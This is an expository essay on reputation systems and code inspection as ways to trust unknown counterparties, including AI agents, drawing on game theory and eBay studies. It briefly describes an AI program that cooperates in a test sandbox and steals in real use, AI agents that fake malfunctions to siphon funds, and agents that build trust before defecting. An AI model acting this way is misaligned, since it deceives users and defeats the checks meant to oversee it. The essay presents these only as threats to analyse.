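# Reputation and Code Inspection as Ways to Trust an Unknown Counterparty

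## What does it take to trust a stranger?

Reputation and code inspection are two ways to judge a counterparty, the other side of a deal, when one knows nothing else about it. A reputation is a record of how the counterparty has treated others. Code inspection means learning what the counterparty will do by reading its decision procedure, proving facts about it, or simulating it. A decision procedure is whatever determines the counterparty's action in a given situation, such as a computer program, a neural network, or the terms of a contract. People have long used reputation to deal with strangers, from merchants at medieval European trade fairs to buyers on eBay. Inspection makes little sense for human beings, because nobody can read them line by line or run them twice, but it becomes possible when software acts on people's behalf.

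Software increasingly deals with strangers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan, act and observe in a loop. These agents buy goods, call outside services and meet other organisations' agents on the open internet, often with no authority to vouch for either side. Reid and colleagues call the resulting difficulty "counterparty opacity", meaning that an agent cannot establish the other side's goals, capabilities or behaviour in advance.

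### Alice and Bobble

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, gave the problem a compact form, a version of what economists call a trust game. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If she accepts and the AI cooperates, the two sides make a profit of $50,000 and split it evenly. But Bobble may have told the AI to defect, which here means faking a malfunction while it siphons off the savings and the profit together. Alice can also walk away. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs are:

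| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | Alice 25, Bobble 25 | Alice −100, Bobble 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | Alice 0, Bobble 0 | Alice 0, Bobble 0 |

If Alice trusts, the two payoffs add up to 50 whatever the AI does, so a betrayal only moves $125,000 from her to Bobble. She could lose four times as much as she could gain. If *p* is the chance that the AI cooperates, her expected payoff from trusting is 25*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8.

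Suppose the two will deal only once and care only about money. Alice can predict that once she hands over her savings, Bobble will defect, because he gets 150 by defecting and 25 by cooperating, and nothing that happens later changes either figure. She would lose 100, so she keeps her money in the bank. Neither gains anything, although each could have gained 25.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Alice would not gain by trusting Bobble, because it would rob her, and Bobble would not gain by planning to cooperate, because Alice has already left. Trust met by cooperation is not an equilibrium, because Bobble could gain another 125 by defecting. Alice walks away in every equilibrium, but the game has many of them, because Bobble's plan doesn't affect its payoff once she has left, and any plan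 to defect at least one time in five is enough to keep her away.

The best-known game of this family is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so two self-interested prisoners both confess and end up worse off than if they had both stayed silent. Mutual confession is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, apparently saw the game as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

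Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are tempted to cheat, but in Alice's game only Bobble is, and Alice has to move first. David Hume described something closer to her position long before game theory existed. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each could help the other, but whoever helps first has no reason to expect help in return, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

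People often trust strangers more than self-interest would predict. Gligor and Wing (2011), in *Towards a Theory of Trust in Networks of Humans and Computers*, describe an experiment in which two anonymous players start with $10 each. One may send their $10 to the other, and the experimenter quadruples it. The receiver, who now has $50, is supposed to send back half but can keep it all. Fourteen of the fifteen players given the choice sent their money, although none would have if everyone were selfish and knew it.

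That is a small sample, and the players were using somebody else's money. The game also requires much less trust from the sender than Bobble requires from Alice. Someone who risks $10 to gain $15 only has to believe that 40% of strangers are honest, compared with 80% for Alice. So the senders may have made the same calculation as the theorists but doubted the premise that everyone on the other side is selfish. Players still punished cheats, even when it cost them money, but rarely did so when a random device had caused the loss. Gligor and Wing conclude that people will accept a given chance of bad luck more readily than the same chance of betrayal. If Alice feels that way, she would need to believe that more than 80% of strangers are honest.

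### Unknown type and temptation

Alice does not know whether Bobble is a firm that would never steal or an opportunist. If it is an opportunist, she has no reason to expect it to be honest, because it would gain more by stealing. Economists call the first problem hidden information and the second hidden action. Plainer names are unknown type and temptation.

*Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, by the economist Steven Tadelis, gives a small example. A buyer pays $15 in advance for an item that he values at $25, and shipping it costs the seller $5. An honest seller ships the item and earns $10, while an opportunist keeps the $15 and sends nothing. The buyer gains $10 from an honest seller and loses $15 to an opportunist, so paying is worth the risk if he thinks at least 60% of sellers are honest. Because this is a one-off sale, an opportunist has no incentive to ship, and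 the buyer can rely only on the chance that the seller is honest.

Suppose the same pair meets again a month later, and the buyer returns only if the first item arrived. An opportunist who cheats immediately gets $15 and no second sale, while one who ships the first item gets $10 now and can cheat for $15 next month. Shipping first is better if the seller values a dollar next month at least a third as much as a dollar today. The second month also helps the buyer, even if he expects every opportunist to cheat at the first chance, because he loses at most once to a cheat but can buy twice from an honest seller. If he is patient, he will take the risk even when only three in seven sellers (about 43%) are honest.

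A record of past conduct can supply both things Alice lacks: some information about Bobble's type, and a motive for an opportunist to behave. As Tadelis points out, the same customer need not come back, as long as later customers will see how the seller treated earlier ones.

These two functions interfere with each other, however. When fear of a bad record stops opportunists from cheating, their records look the same as those of honest sellers. A clean record then shows only that the seller has had reason to behave so far, not that the seller is honest. Tadelis's opportunist ships in the first month and cheats in the second. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) calls the deliberate version of this "reputation milking", in which a party behaves well to build trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. A record of pizza orders would therefore give Alice only weak evidence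 of how her counterparty will behave when she hands over $100,000.

Suppose Alice could instead inspect exactly what Bobble has told the AI to do. She would no longer need to judge the company's character or incentives, only to know what the program does when it is holding her savings. Even a greedy firm would suit her if it ran an honest program. Gligor and Wing even argue that a person who can easily verify what they receive has no need to trust the sender. In their sense, trusting means making oneself vulnerable to the sender without that protection. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the word more loosely, for a private threshold that depends on the task, while reputation is the public history that may or may not meet it. That usage fits Alice's case, because her threshold is 80% and either reputation or inspection might provide enough evidence to meet it.

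Reading a fixed program is a better basis for trust than hearing a promise, because intentions can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses players whose intentions are fully visible to others, a property that the philosopher David Gauthier called transparency, and questions why anyone should expect such a player to carry out an intention when the player would gain by dropping it. Bobble's managers could sincerely intend to cooperate on Monday and reconsider on Tuesday with the money in front of them. A fixed program is an algorithm that settles in advance what kind of player Alice will meet, so she can read it as a commitment.

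Bobble may want that commitment as much as Alice does. If she can see the program and will walk away from any that would rob her, Bobble can no longer get 150 and must choose between 25 and nothing. This assumes that Alice can inspect the program for free and without error. Otherwise, the calculation changes.

### What a record needs

Hu and Rong compared the trust mechanisms in several protocols for AI agents. They list three assumptions behind reputation: identities last long enough for history to matter, participants report honestly, and the parties expect further dealings they care about.

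Identity is the easiest of these to lose. If Bobble can close on Friday and reopen on Monday under a new name, its bad record stays with the old name. It can invent satisfied customers just as easily. Reid and colleagues make the same point about AI agents on open networks, where an agent can defect and return under a new identity if nobody has the authority to issue identities.

Honest reporting is hard, partly because the victim has to know what happened. Bobble's AI fakes a malfunction, so Alice might well report bad luck instead of theft. The people or programs that pass reports along can also distort them. Reid and colleagues note that language models give too much weight to praise relative to criticism when they gather and relay opinions about others. The researchers wanted reputation systems for agents to correct that bias and resist false identities, but found that no deployed system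 did either as of August 2026.

Bobble has to expect enough future business that it would not give it up for an extra $125,000 today. This requires later customers to check Bobble's record and act on it. A firm that is about to close has no future business to protect. A new firm has no record to show customers, whether or not it is honest.

### What inspection needs

Inspection has other requirements, but it doesn't depend on how long the counterparty has existed or will continue to exist. Bobble's program would be just as informative if Bobble had opened yesterday and were due to shut tomorrow.

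Alice first needs access to the procedure, and Bobble has to be willing to give it. Kovařík and colleagues point out that disclosure may conflict with privacy and trade secrets, and a company whose only product is an AI has an obvious reason not to reveal how it works.

Alice then has to understand the program she has been given, or hire someone who does. Gligor and Wing note that verifying a program's behaviour can be undecidable, meaning that no method gives the right answer for every program. In other cases, they note, the check is possible but costs more than the deal is worth. Alice could instead run the program in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to see what it does. Kovařík and colleagues warn that this works only if the program cannot tell the test from real use, because otherwise it can cooperate in the sandbox and steal afterwards.

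Finally, she needs proof that the program she examined is the one that will handle her money. Bobble might give her fake source code, or share the real code and change it the next day. Even if the code is genuine and correct, the system may not behave as she expects. Gligor and Wing's examples are a system that restarts in a bad state after a crash, one that is misconfigured, and one that acts on doubtful input from a human. If Bobble's program follows whatever instructions head office sends, Alice can read every line correctly and still not know whether she will be robbed.

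Cryptographic proof does not remove this last difficulty. Hu and Rong write that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment". An agent can give a valid proof that it carried out a harmful policy, so somebody still has to decide which behaviour is worth proving.

These requirements differ enough that one mechanism can often work where the other cannot, but both depend on a link between the evidence and the party Alice will face: the record has to belong to this Bobble, and the code has to be what this Bobble runs. A software update can break either link. Hu and Rong recommend treating a major update, such as new model weights (the learned numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour), as the start of a new probationary period. This seems right, because a record earned with the old model is only partly evidence about the new one.

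### Contracts, courts, escrow and stakes

Alice could also take the more ordinary route of signing a contract and suing if the money disappeared. Bakos and Dellarocas, in *Cooperation Without Enforcement?*, compare litigation and online reputation as two ways to get a party to cooperate when it would rather not. But a lawsuit works only if a court can reach Bobble and Alice can persuade the court that the malfunction was a theft.

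Alice could use escrow, where a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed. That helps if she has more reason to trust the third party than to trust Bobble. Or Bobble could post a stake, a deposit that it forfeits if it defects. With the payoffs above, the deposit would have to exceed $125,000 to make defection the worse choice, and be larger still if some thefts went unnoticed. That is more than the savings Alice is handing over, so only a fairly rich Bobble could offer it. Hu and Rong observe that stakes also do little against an adversary willing to lose the deposit to do damage.

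Another possibility is to limit what the AI can do, for instance by letting it invest the money but never withdraw it. Insurance would reduce the loss from a theft without changing the risk of one.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for AI agents that deal across organisations with no prior trust, offers several of these mechanisms. Developers can choose between feedback from clients, re-execution of the work by parties who have posted stakes, and proofs or hardware-based checks of the computation. Security is meant to rise with the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to a medical diagnosis.

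## How does a record of past conduct keep a stranger honest?

Suppose Bobble deals with one Alice after another. Each Alice comes only once, but she can look up how Bobble treated the Alices before her, and she hands over her savings only if she finds no theft. Bobble is an opportunist that cares only about money. Whether it stays honest depends on two probabilities. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another deal follows the current one. The detection probability, q, is the chance that a betrayal gets onto the record and later Alices see it.

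If Bobble always cooperates, it earns 25 today (in thousands of dollars, as before), another 25 with probability δ, another 25 with probability δ², and so on. These add up to V = 25/(1 − δ), which is what a clean record is worth to it. If it steals once and then goes back to behaving well, it gets 150 today. With probability q the theft comes out and its business is over. Otherwise it carries on with a clean record. So Bobble compares

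25 + δV (cooperate now) with 150 + δ(1 − q)V (steal now).

Cooperating is at least as good if δqV is at least 125. Substituting for V gives

δq/(1 − δ) ≥ 5.

The 5 is the extra $125,000 from stealing divided by the $25,000 from an honest dealing, and δ/(1 − δ) is the number of further dealings Bobble can expect. Bobble therefore stays honest if that number multiplied by the chance of getting caught is at least 5. The same condition covers repeated theft, because if a single theft is never profitable, a series of thefts isn't either.

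| Detection probability q | Smallest δ that keeps Bobble honest | Further dealings it must expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.980 | 50 |

The last row may be the realistic one for a thief that fakes malfunctions. Even then, meeting the condition makes honesty possible but does not guarantee it. If every Alice expects Bobble to rob her whatever the record shows, they will all stay away, and Bobble will have no future business to protect.

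Honest AI systems malfunction too, and some of those malfunctions will be recorded as thefts. Suppose this happens in a fraction f of honest dealings, and a single recorded theft still ends Bobble's business. The smallest δ that keeps Bobble honest then rises from 5/(5 + q) to 5/(5 + q − 6f). With q at 0.1, a false-alarm rate of 1% means that Bobble must expect 125 further dealings instead of 50. Once f reaches a sixth of q, no δ below 1 is enough, because an honest firm will lose its reputation to false alarms so soon that it does at least as well by stealing first. Replacing the permanent ban with a suspension doesn't help, because it weakens the deterrent as much as it protects honest firms.

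### Punishment by people the cheat never met

The Alices don't know each other, so they need some way to learn how Bobble has treated the others. Suppose that 100 clients deal with Bobble repeatedly in random order, and each remembers only what it did to her. Bobble then loses only one client in a hundred if it steals, so it must expect 500 further dealings, instead of five, to stay honest. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a similar comparison for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players pair off at random. With a shared record, cooperation is an equilibrium once δ reaches one half. If players remember only their own partners, his bound for a population of 100 is about 0.995.

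Merchants used reputation to keep each other honest long before anyone modelled it. *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems* (Jurca, 2007) recounts an early eleventh-century letter by Khalluf ben Musa, who sold pepper in Palermo for a partner in Alexandria. The market was poor, and Khalluf sold his partner's pepper for 133 because he feared suspicion if he held it any longer. New buyers arrived the night before the ships sailed, and he sold his own pepper for 140 to 142. He shared the gain with his partner, even though he ended the partnership in the same letter. His partner had no more business to withhold from him, but other traders did, and they could learn how he had behaved. Both men were Maghribi, a community of Jewish merchants who told each other how their partners had performed.

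Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that cooperation in such a community can survive even if players know nothing beyond their own experience. The mechanism is contagion, in which anyone who is betrayed starts betraying everybody, so the number of cheats roughly doubles each round. In a population of 1,000, a single betrayal reaches nearly everyone in about a dozen rounds, and patient players behave well to avoid setting this off. Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) extends the result to a wider range of payoffs and shows that the punishment need not last forever.

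Contagion seems a poor way to design a market, because an accident starts the same collapse as deliberate cheating. Ellison allowed for occasional errors, but the result depends on how common they are. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, note that his argument gives full cooperation if errors become vanishingly rare before the population becomes large. If the population is so large that somebody makes an error in every round, the value of cooperation falls to zero. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* reports that many later models avoided this problem by leaving errors out. It includes them and finds that community enforcement suits low-stakes relationships. Contagion doesn't help Alice in any case, because she deals only once and would have no later partner to cheat in turn.

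Kandori's other main result fits her better. If each player carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and the community updates the labels by a fixed rule, the community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, associate exclusion with small groups, whose members can observe each other accurately, and contagion with large ones. A reliable label lets a large group use exclusion too.

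Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast described an institution that produced such labels in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990). Merchants came to the Champagne fairs from all over Europe, and no state could make them pay their debts once they had gone home. In the model, a private judge, the "law merchant", keeps a list of unpaid judgments. Before a deal, a trader can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other side is on the list. A cheated trader can bring a case only if he made that enquiry first. If the judge awards damages, nobody forces the loser to pay, but an unpaid award goes on the list and scares off future partners.

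The rule about enquiring first gives each trader a private reason to check the other party's record, because a trader who skips the enquiry cannot sue. Without the rule, checking would seem like a waste of money when everybody was honest, but if nobody checked, honesty would stop being profitable. The drawback is that traders pay the fee on every deal, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong.

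A label can also be too simple. Suppose a player's record counts defections but leaves out the circumstances. Someone who punishes a cheat by defecting then gets the same mark as the cheat. Daniel Clark, Drew Fudenberg and Alexander Wolitzky worked out when such records are good enough in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (2020). In their model, players stay in good standing until their recorded defections reach some limit, which leaves room for accidents. This robustly supports cooperation if defecting is more tempting against a defector than against a cooperator. In the opposite case it doesn't, because people in good standing are too reluctant to punish. Alice's game avoids this problem because she punishes Bobble by walking away. She loses nothing by doing so and harms nobody's record, so a count of Bobble's thefts is all she needs.

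### Records as evidence of type

So far, every Alice has known that Bobble would steal if stealing were profitable. The record worked as a threat but gave her no information about Bobble's character. A second body of theory assumes that she is unsure what sort of firm she is dealing with.

If Bobble knows which client will be its last, it will rob her. She foresees this and stays away, so Bobble has nothing to lose by robbing the client before her, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. The threat of lost business therefore can't keep Bobble honest when the last client is known, even if she is a hundred clients away. Two 1982 papers, *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, studied the same problem for a chain store that wants to deter rivals in one town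 after another. They found that if the rivals have even a small doubt about what kind of store they face, this backward reasoning no longer holds.

Their reasoning also applies to Alice. Let μ be the chance that Bobble is a firm that never steals, and suppose every theft is visible. The last Alice trusts Bobble if μ is at least 0.8. One dealing earlier, an opportunist can cooperate just often enough that seeing no theft raises the last Alice's belief that Bobble never steals to exactly 0.8. The total probability of cooperation is then μ/0.8, which reaches the required 80% when μ is 0.64. Each further dealing multiplies the threshold by 0.8, so with *k* dealings left, Alice trusts Bobble if μ is at least 0.8 to the power *k*. That is about 11% for ten dealings and below 1% for 21.

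Suppose one firm in a hundred is honest, and a firm called Bobble will deal with a hundred clients one after another. If Bobble is an opportunist, it will treat the first 79 clients exactly as an honest firm would, then steal from the last 21 with some probability. A clean record during the first 79 dealings is therefore no evidence that Bobble is honest, but those clients are right to rely on it because even an opportunist would treat them honestly.

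Fudenberg and David Levine proved a more general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). If customers see any chance, however small, that the firm is a type that always behaves well, a patient enough firm can secure nearly the profit it would get if it could bind itself to behave well. The proof limits how often cooperation can surprise customers. Whenever an Alice thinks cooperation less than 80% likely and Bobble cooperates anyway, the probability that Bobble is honest grows by at least a quarter. Starting from 1%, this can happen at most 20 times, because a 21st would push the probability above 100%. After that, customers must think cooperation at least 80% likely as long as Bobble keeps cooperating.

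But this argument holds only if customers see what the firm does even when they distrust it. If Alice walks away, she sees nothing, and the next customer knows no more than she did. An honest firm could therefore never get a customer, and Fudenberg and Levine acknowledged that their result can fail in games of this kind. Either someone has to take the first risk, or Bobble has to find a way to show its conduct without endangering anyone's savings.

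An opportunist would prefer a reputation for stealing occasionally to one for perfect honesty. If Alices were sure that Bobble stole just under one time in five, they would still deal with Bobble. Bobble would make almost 50 per dealing on average, twice the honest profit, and the Alices would make almost nothing.

Many practical scoring systems take the type theory literally. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2014) assumes that each agent's trustworthiness doesn't respond to incentives, so a score is meant to tell good agents from bad ones, not to make anyone behave. It tracks how certain an estimate is as well as its level, since 100 good outcomes in 200 dealings support a firmer judgement than one in two. This works well for a contractor who is careless at a steady rate, but it is dangerous against a strategist. If Alice starts out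 thinking every rate of good outcomes is equally likely, three good dealings raise her estimate to 80%, and an opportunist will readily behave well three times to gain her trust.

The two theories also lead to different advice about a firm that has a clean ten-year record but is closing next week. If the firm stayed honest only to protect its future business, Alice should leave, because it no longer has any future business to protect. If the record reveals the firm's type, she might stay, but only if honest firms are common or the firm passed up chances to steal that an opportunist would have taken.

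### Why good names fade

In the story of the hundred clients, every theft was visible. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson, 2004) proves that an opportunist can't keep pretending to be honest indefinitely when clients see only malfunctions that may or may not have been thefts.

Suppose customers have become almost certain that Bobble is honest. One more malfunction will hardly change their minds, so Bobble loses little business by stealing, and it starts to steal occasionally. Its clients then suffer malfunctions more often than an honest firm's clients would, and over a long enough record the difference becomes obvious. Customers eventually learn that Bobble is an opportunist, and from then on both sides behave as if everyone had always known it. Even then, the threat of losing future business can keep Bobble honest if it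 expects enough of it.

The theorem is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result, which concerns the firm's total profit from the start. The firm can earn most of that profit before its reputation fades, so the result offers less assurance to a customer who arrives late.

For a reputation to last, something has to keep renewing the doubt about what Bobble is. Changes of ownership that customers don't notice can do this. In Mailath and Samuelson's *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), a competent firm keeps making an effort because customers always suspect that an incompetent owner may have taken over the name. Doubt can also return when customers see only recent dealings. Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz found in *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* (2014) that a firm then goes through cycles, in which it builds up trust, exploits it, waits for the evidence to drop out of view and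 starts again. Mehmet Ekmekci showed in *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (2011) that a marketplace can maintain stronger incentives by publishing only a coarse rating instead of the full history, because customers then never become so certain about the firm that its conduct stops mattering.

### Cheap names

Both theories assume that the record stays with the firm. In *Digital Reputation for Virtual Communities*, Garg and Battiti (2005) thought it was easy to create a dozen online accounts in ten minutes. They concluded that systems based on past transactions could provide trust if someone solved the problem of identity. Solving it would still leave the problems of deadlines and fading.

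Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Friedman and Resnick cite a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found her out and expelled her, she took her stories to other groups, and was last heard of claiming to be dying of AIDS. After a similar hoax in a group for parents of premature babies, members agreed to give a coordinator information to verify that they were such parents. Suspicion in the group put off some newcomers.

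In Alice's game, whitewashing means that Bobble loses only the cost of starting again when it gets caught, instead of all its future business. If a new name costs F, honesty requires δqF to be at least 125. With certain detection and δ at 0.9, F must be about 139. An honest newcomer has to pay this too, because Alice can't tell it apart from a returning thief. The fee takes more than half of the 250 that its whole future is worth. Bobble also has to pay before it touches anyone's savings, because a firm that has paid little so far has little to lose. If δ falls to 0.833, the fee equals everything an honest firm could ever earn, and at any lower δ no honest firm would enter.

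Friedman and Resnick tested whether a community could do without such charges and still welcome strangers. In their model, a large population plays a Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Each round, some players leave permanently and the same number of new ones arrive, and anyone can take a new name for free. If names were permanent, players could punish whoever had misbehaved in the previous round. With free names, a punished player can return as a newcomer. Everyone could instead agree to stop cooperating after any betrayal, but then one malicious player or one mistaken keystroke would end cooperation for everyone.

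A community can keep strangers honest by making newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. Established players then have something to lose by changing names. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the community loses about 5% of the value of full cooperation under this arrangement. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium can do significantly better when the population is large and players make occasional mistakes. On this account, suspicion of newcomers is unavoidable where names are easy to replace, even in a well-designed community.

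In practice, the dues newcomers face are usually milder. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and among traders of *Magic* playing cards, the person without a reputation mails their card first. A cash entry fee would waste less, since somebody receives the money, but it is harder on the poor. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a dollar matters a hundred times more to poor players than to wealthy ones. A fee large enough to deter a wealthy cheat is then about ten times what a poor player could gain from taking part.

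"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors having an intermediary give each person a single lifelong pseudonym for each community. The person seals the chosen pseudonym in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has never applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter inside. The applicant can now prove that the pseudonym is genuine, although the intermediary has never seen it. Cryptographers can do the same with digital signatures. Anyone may still use an ordinary disposable name, but doing so suggests that they plan to cheat, so in equilibrium nobody does. The scheme works only if the intermediary can tell when the same person applies twice. That is hard enough with people. With a company that can register a subsidiary, or software that anyone can copy, somebody must first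 decide what counts as one person.

A permanent name also becomes an asset, which may help with the deadline problem. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which a departing player can sell its name, so it has a reason to behave well until the end. But the buyer's customers then rely on a record that somebody else earned.

### False crowds

Bobble can also hold many names at once. John Douceur named this trick in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as many, except under assumptions that are unrealistic for a large network. For example, even if every identity had to solve a computing puzzle at the same moment, a party with a hundred times the usual computing power could pass as a hundred people.

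Sybils can praise Bobble and bury reports of its thefts, which lowers q. How much this happens on real platforms has to be measured, but we can work out in theory which scoring rules are vulnerable to it. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, treated a reputation system as a graph whose arrows show how much one participant trusts another. A scoring rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of arrows, so that swapping participants' names would only swap their scores. Symmetry sounds like basic fairness, and PageRank, the rule on which Google built its search engine, is symmetric.

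Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule, meaning one that doesn't depend on participants' names, can stop a participant from using fake identities (Sybils) to climb the ranking, apart from trivial rules such as giving everyone the same score. The attacker creates a fake copy of every other participant and connects the copies to itself in the same pattern as the originals. The graph then has two identical halves joined at the attacker, so a symmetric rule must give each fake the same score as its original. One of the fakes is a copy of the most trusted participant, so the attacker controls an identity that ties for first place. Loiseau notes that the impossibility holds even for an attacker who can add only one extra identity.

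The escape is to score everyone from a particular person's point of view. In this small example the numbers show how much trust each party places in another:

- Alice trusts Carol 4, Dan 2 and a rival firm, Acme, 3.
- Carol trusts Bobble 3 and Dan trusts Bobble 1.
- Bobble trusts Acme 2.

A symmetric rule might add up the trust each firm receives, which gives Bobble 4 and Acme 5. A maximum-flow rule treats the arrows as pipes and calculates the most that could flow from Alice to each firm. Bobble can get 3 through Carol and 1 through Dan, for a total of 4. Acme can get 3 directly and 2 through Bobble, for a total of 5, so the two rules give the same scores until Bobble begins to cheat.

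| | Trust received: Bobble, Acme | Maximum flow from Alice: Bobble, Acme |
|---|---|---|
| Honest graph | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 1,000 Sybils each trust Bobble 1 | 1,004, 5 | 4, 5 |
| No Sybils, but Bobble withdraws its trust in Acme | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |

The Sybils can't raise Bobble's flow score, because any flow from Alice to them must pass through Bobble first. Only real people such as Carol and Dan can raise it. But Bobble can still overtake Acme by withdrawing the praise it has given. Loiseau therefore says that maximum flow prevents participants from raising their own scores but not from improving their rank. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), however, call it rank-proof in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. The disagreement seems to be about whether withdrawing praise counts as part of the attack.

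Ranking firms by the number of steps from Alice also solves this. Acme is one step away and Bobble is two, and Bobble can't change that with its own arrows. But the rule ignores most of the evidence. A firm that a thousand of Alice's friends recommend would score the same as a firm that one friend recommends.

Stannat and colleagues raise a more serious problem with maximum flow. Bobble can pass its trust on to its Sybils, each of which can then get a score of 4 from Alice. Although no single identity scores higher than Bobble did, a thousand of them total 4,000. If people grant favours to each identity according to its score, the attacker can take an unlimited amount in return for a fixed amount of honest work. Alice would have to cap what she risks on the whole group behind Carol and Dan, rather than on each member.

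Limiting the damage from manipulation may be more realistic than preventing it entirely. PageRank scores a page by how often it is visited by a random surfer, who follows links and occasionally jumps to a random page. A page that links only to an accomplice, which links straight back, traps the surfer in a loop and can triple or quadruple its score. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) instead scores a page by how likely the surfer is to reach it before the next jump. A page can't change its own score by changing its links, because the surfer has already reached it before following them. It also can't use those links to overtake a page with at least twice its score. Sybils (fake identities) help only if the surfer's jumps can land on them, and a designer can prevent this by restricting the jumps to a fixed set of trusted pages. *Provably manipulation-resistant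 reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) also offers a system with a proven guarantee, and compares the usual reliance on secret algorithms and ad hoc fixes to cryptography before its modern foundations.

These defences need a trustworthy starting point, and a newcomer may not have one. If Alice has never dealt with anybody, no trust flows from her, so maximum flow gives every firm a score of zero. She can borrow somebody else's list of trusted participants, but then she has to trust whoever made it.

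## How well do rating systems work in practice?

A marketplace operator can give newcomers a starting point, which a trust network alone lacks. eBay runs the accounts, lets two people rate each other only after they complete an auction, and shows the results to everyone. In its early years, a seller's score was the number of users who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated the seller negatively.

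In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured what a good score is worth. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000, with a single negative rating. He put together 200 matched pairs of lots and chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which under one of seven new accounts. Because he supplied the same goods and service under every name, the experiment avoided a problem with earlier studies, which compared different sellers and so could not separate the value of the score from that of better descriptions and quicker replies.

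The established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Buyers were willing to pay the established account about 8% more, or roughly $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 19%. Some of the premium may come from Swanson's old customers, who did 24% of the bidding on the established account's lots and 11% on the new accounts' lots.

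This discount is a measured example of the dues that newcomers pay. It is less clear whether it is large enough to keep sellers honest. A seller who takes $15 for a lot and keeps the postcards gains at most about $15, which is what the premium earns him on a dozen sales. Swanson listed dozens of items a week, so he would lose money by cheating if one theft cost him the whole premium, but one more complaint among 2,000 compliments would be unlikely to do that.

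In an experiment on eBay, researchers found no significant difference between what buyers would pay new sellers with complaints and new sellers without them, though a complaint should hurt a new seller more than an established one. Earlier complaints did predict problems. On one day in 1999, eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and one earlier neutral or negative rating had problems with 2.5% of their sales, compared with 0.7% for similar sellers with clean records. To test whether buyers took notice, the researchers used fictitious accounts to buy from three of Swanson's new names and complain that the goods were not as described. They then sold 35 more matched pairs. The names with complaints sold 14 lots and the names without sold 16.

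The sample was small, and two of the complaints looked suspicious because they arrived within a minute of each other. But Resnick and colleagues think most buyers never clicked to the page where the complaints appeared. They cite a study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu that found the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display a percentage in 2003. The detection probability *q* therefore depends on page design as well as on whether victims complain.

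### A perfect record in the laboratory

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, removed this problem by showing every buyer a complete and truthful record of the seller's past conduct. Their 144 students played 30 rounds, mostly alternating between buying and selling. The buyer and seller each started a round with 35 cents. The buyer could keep his money or spend it on an item worth 50 cents to him, which cost the seller 20 cents to supply. If the seller shipped, both ended the round with 50 cents; otherwise the buyer had nothing and the seller had 70. Buying therefore made the buyer better off on average if the chance of shipping was above 70%.

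When strangers met without any record, buyers paid 37% of the time. With a record of each seller's past shipments, buyers paid 56% of the time, and there were 2.8 times as many completed trades. But when the same two people stayed together for all 30 rounds, buyers paid 83% of the time.

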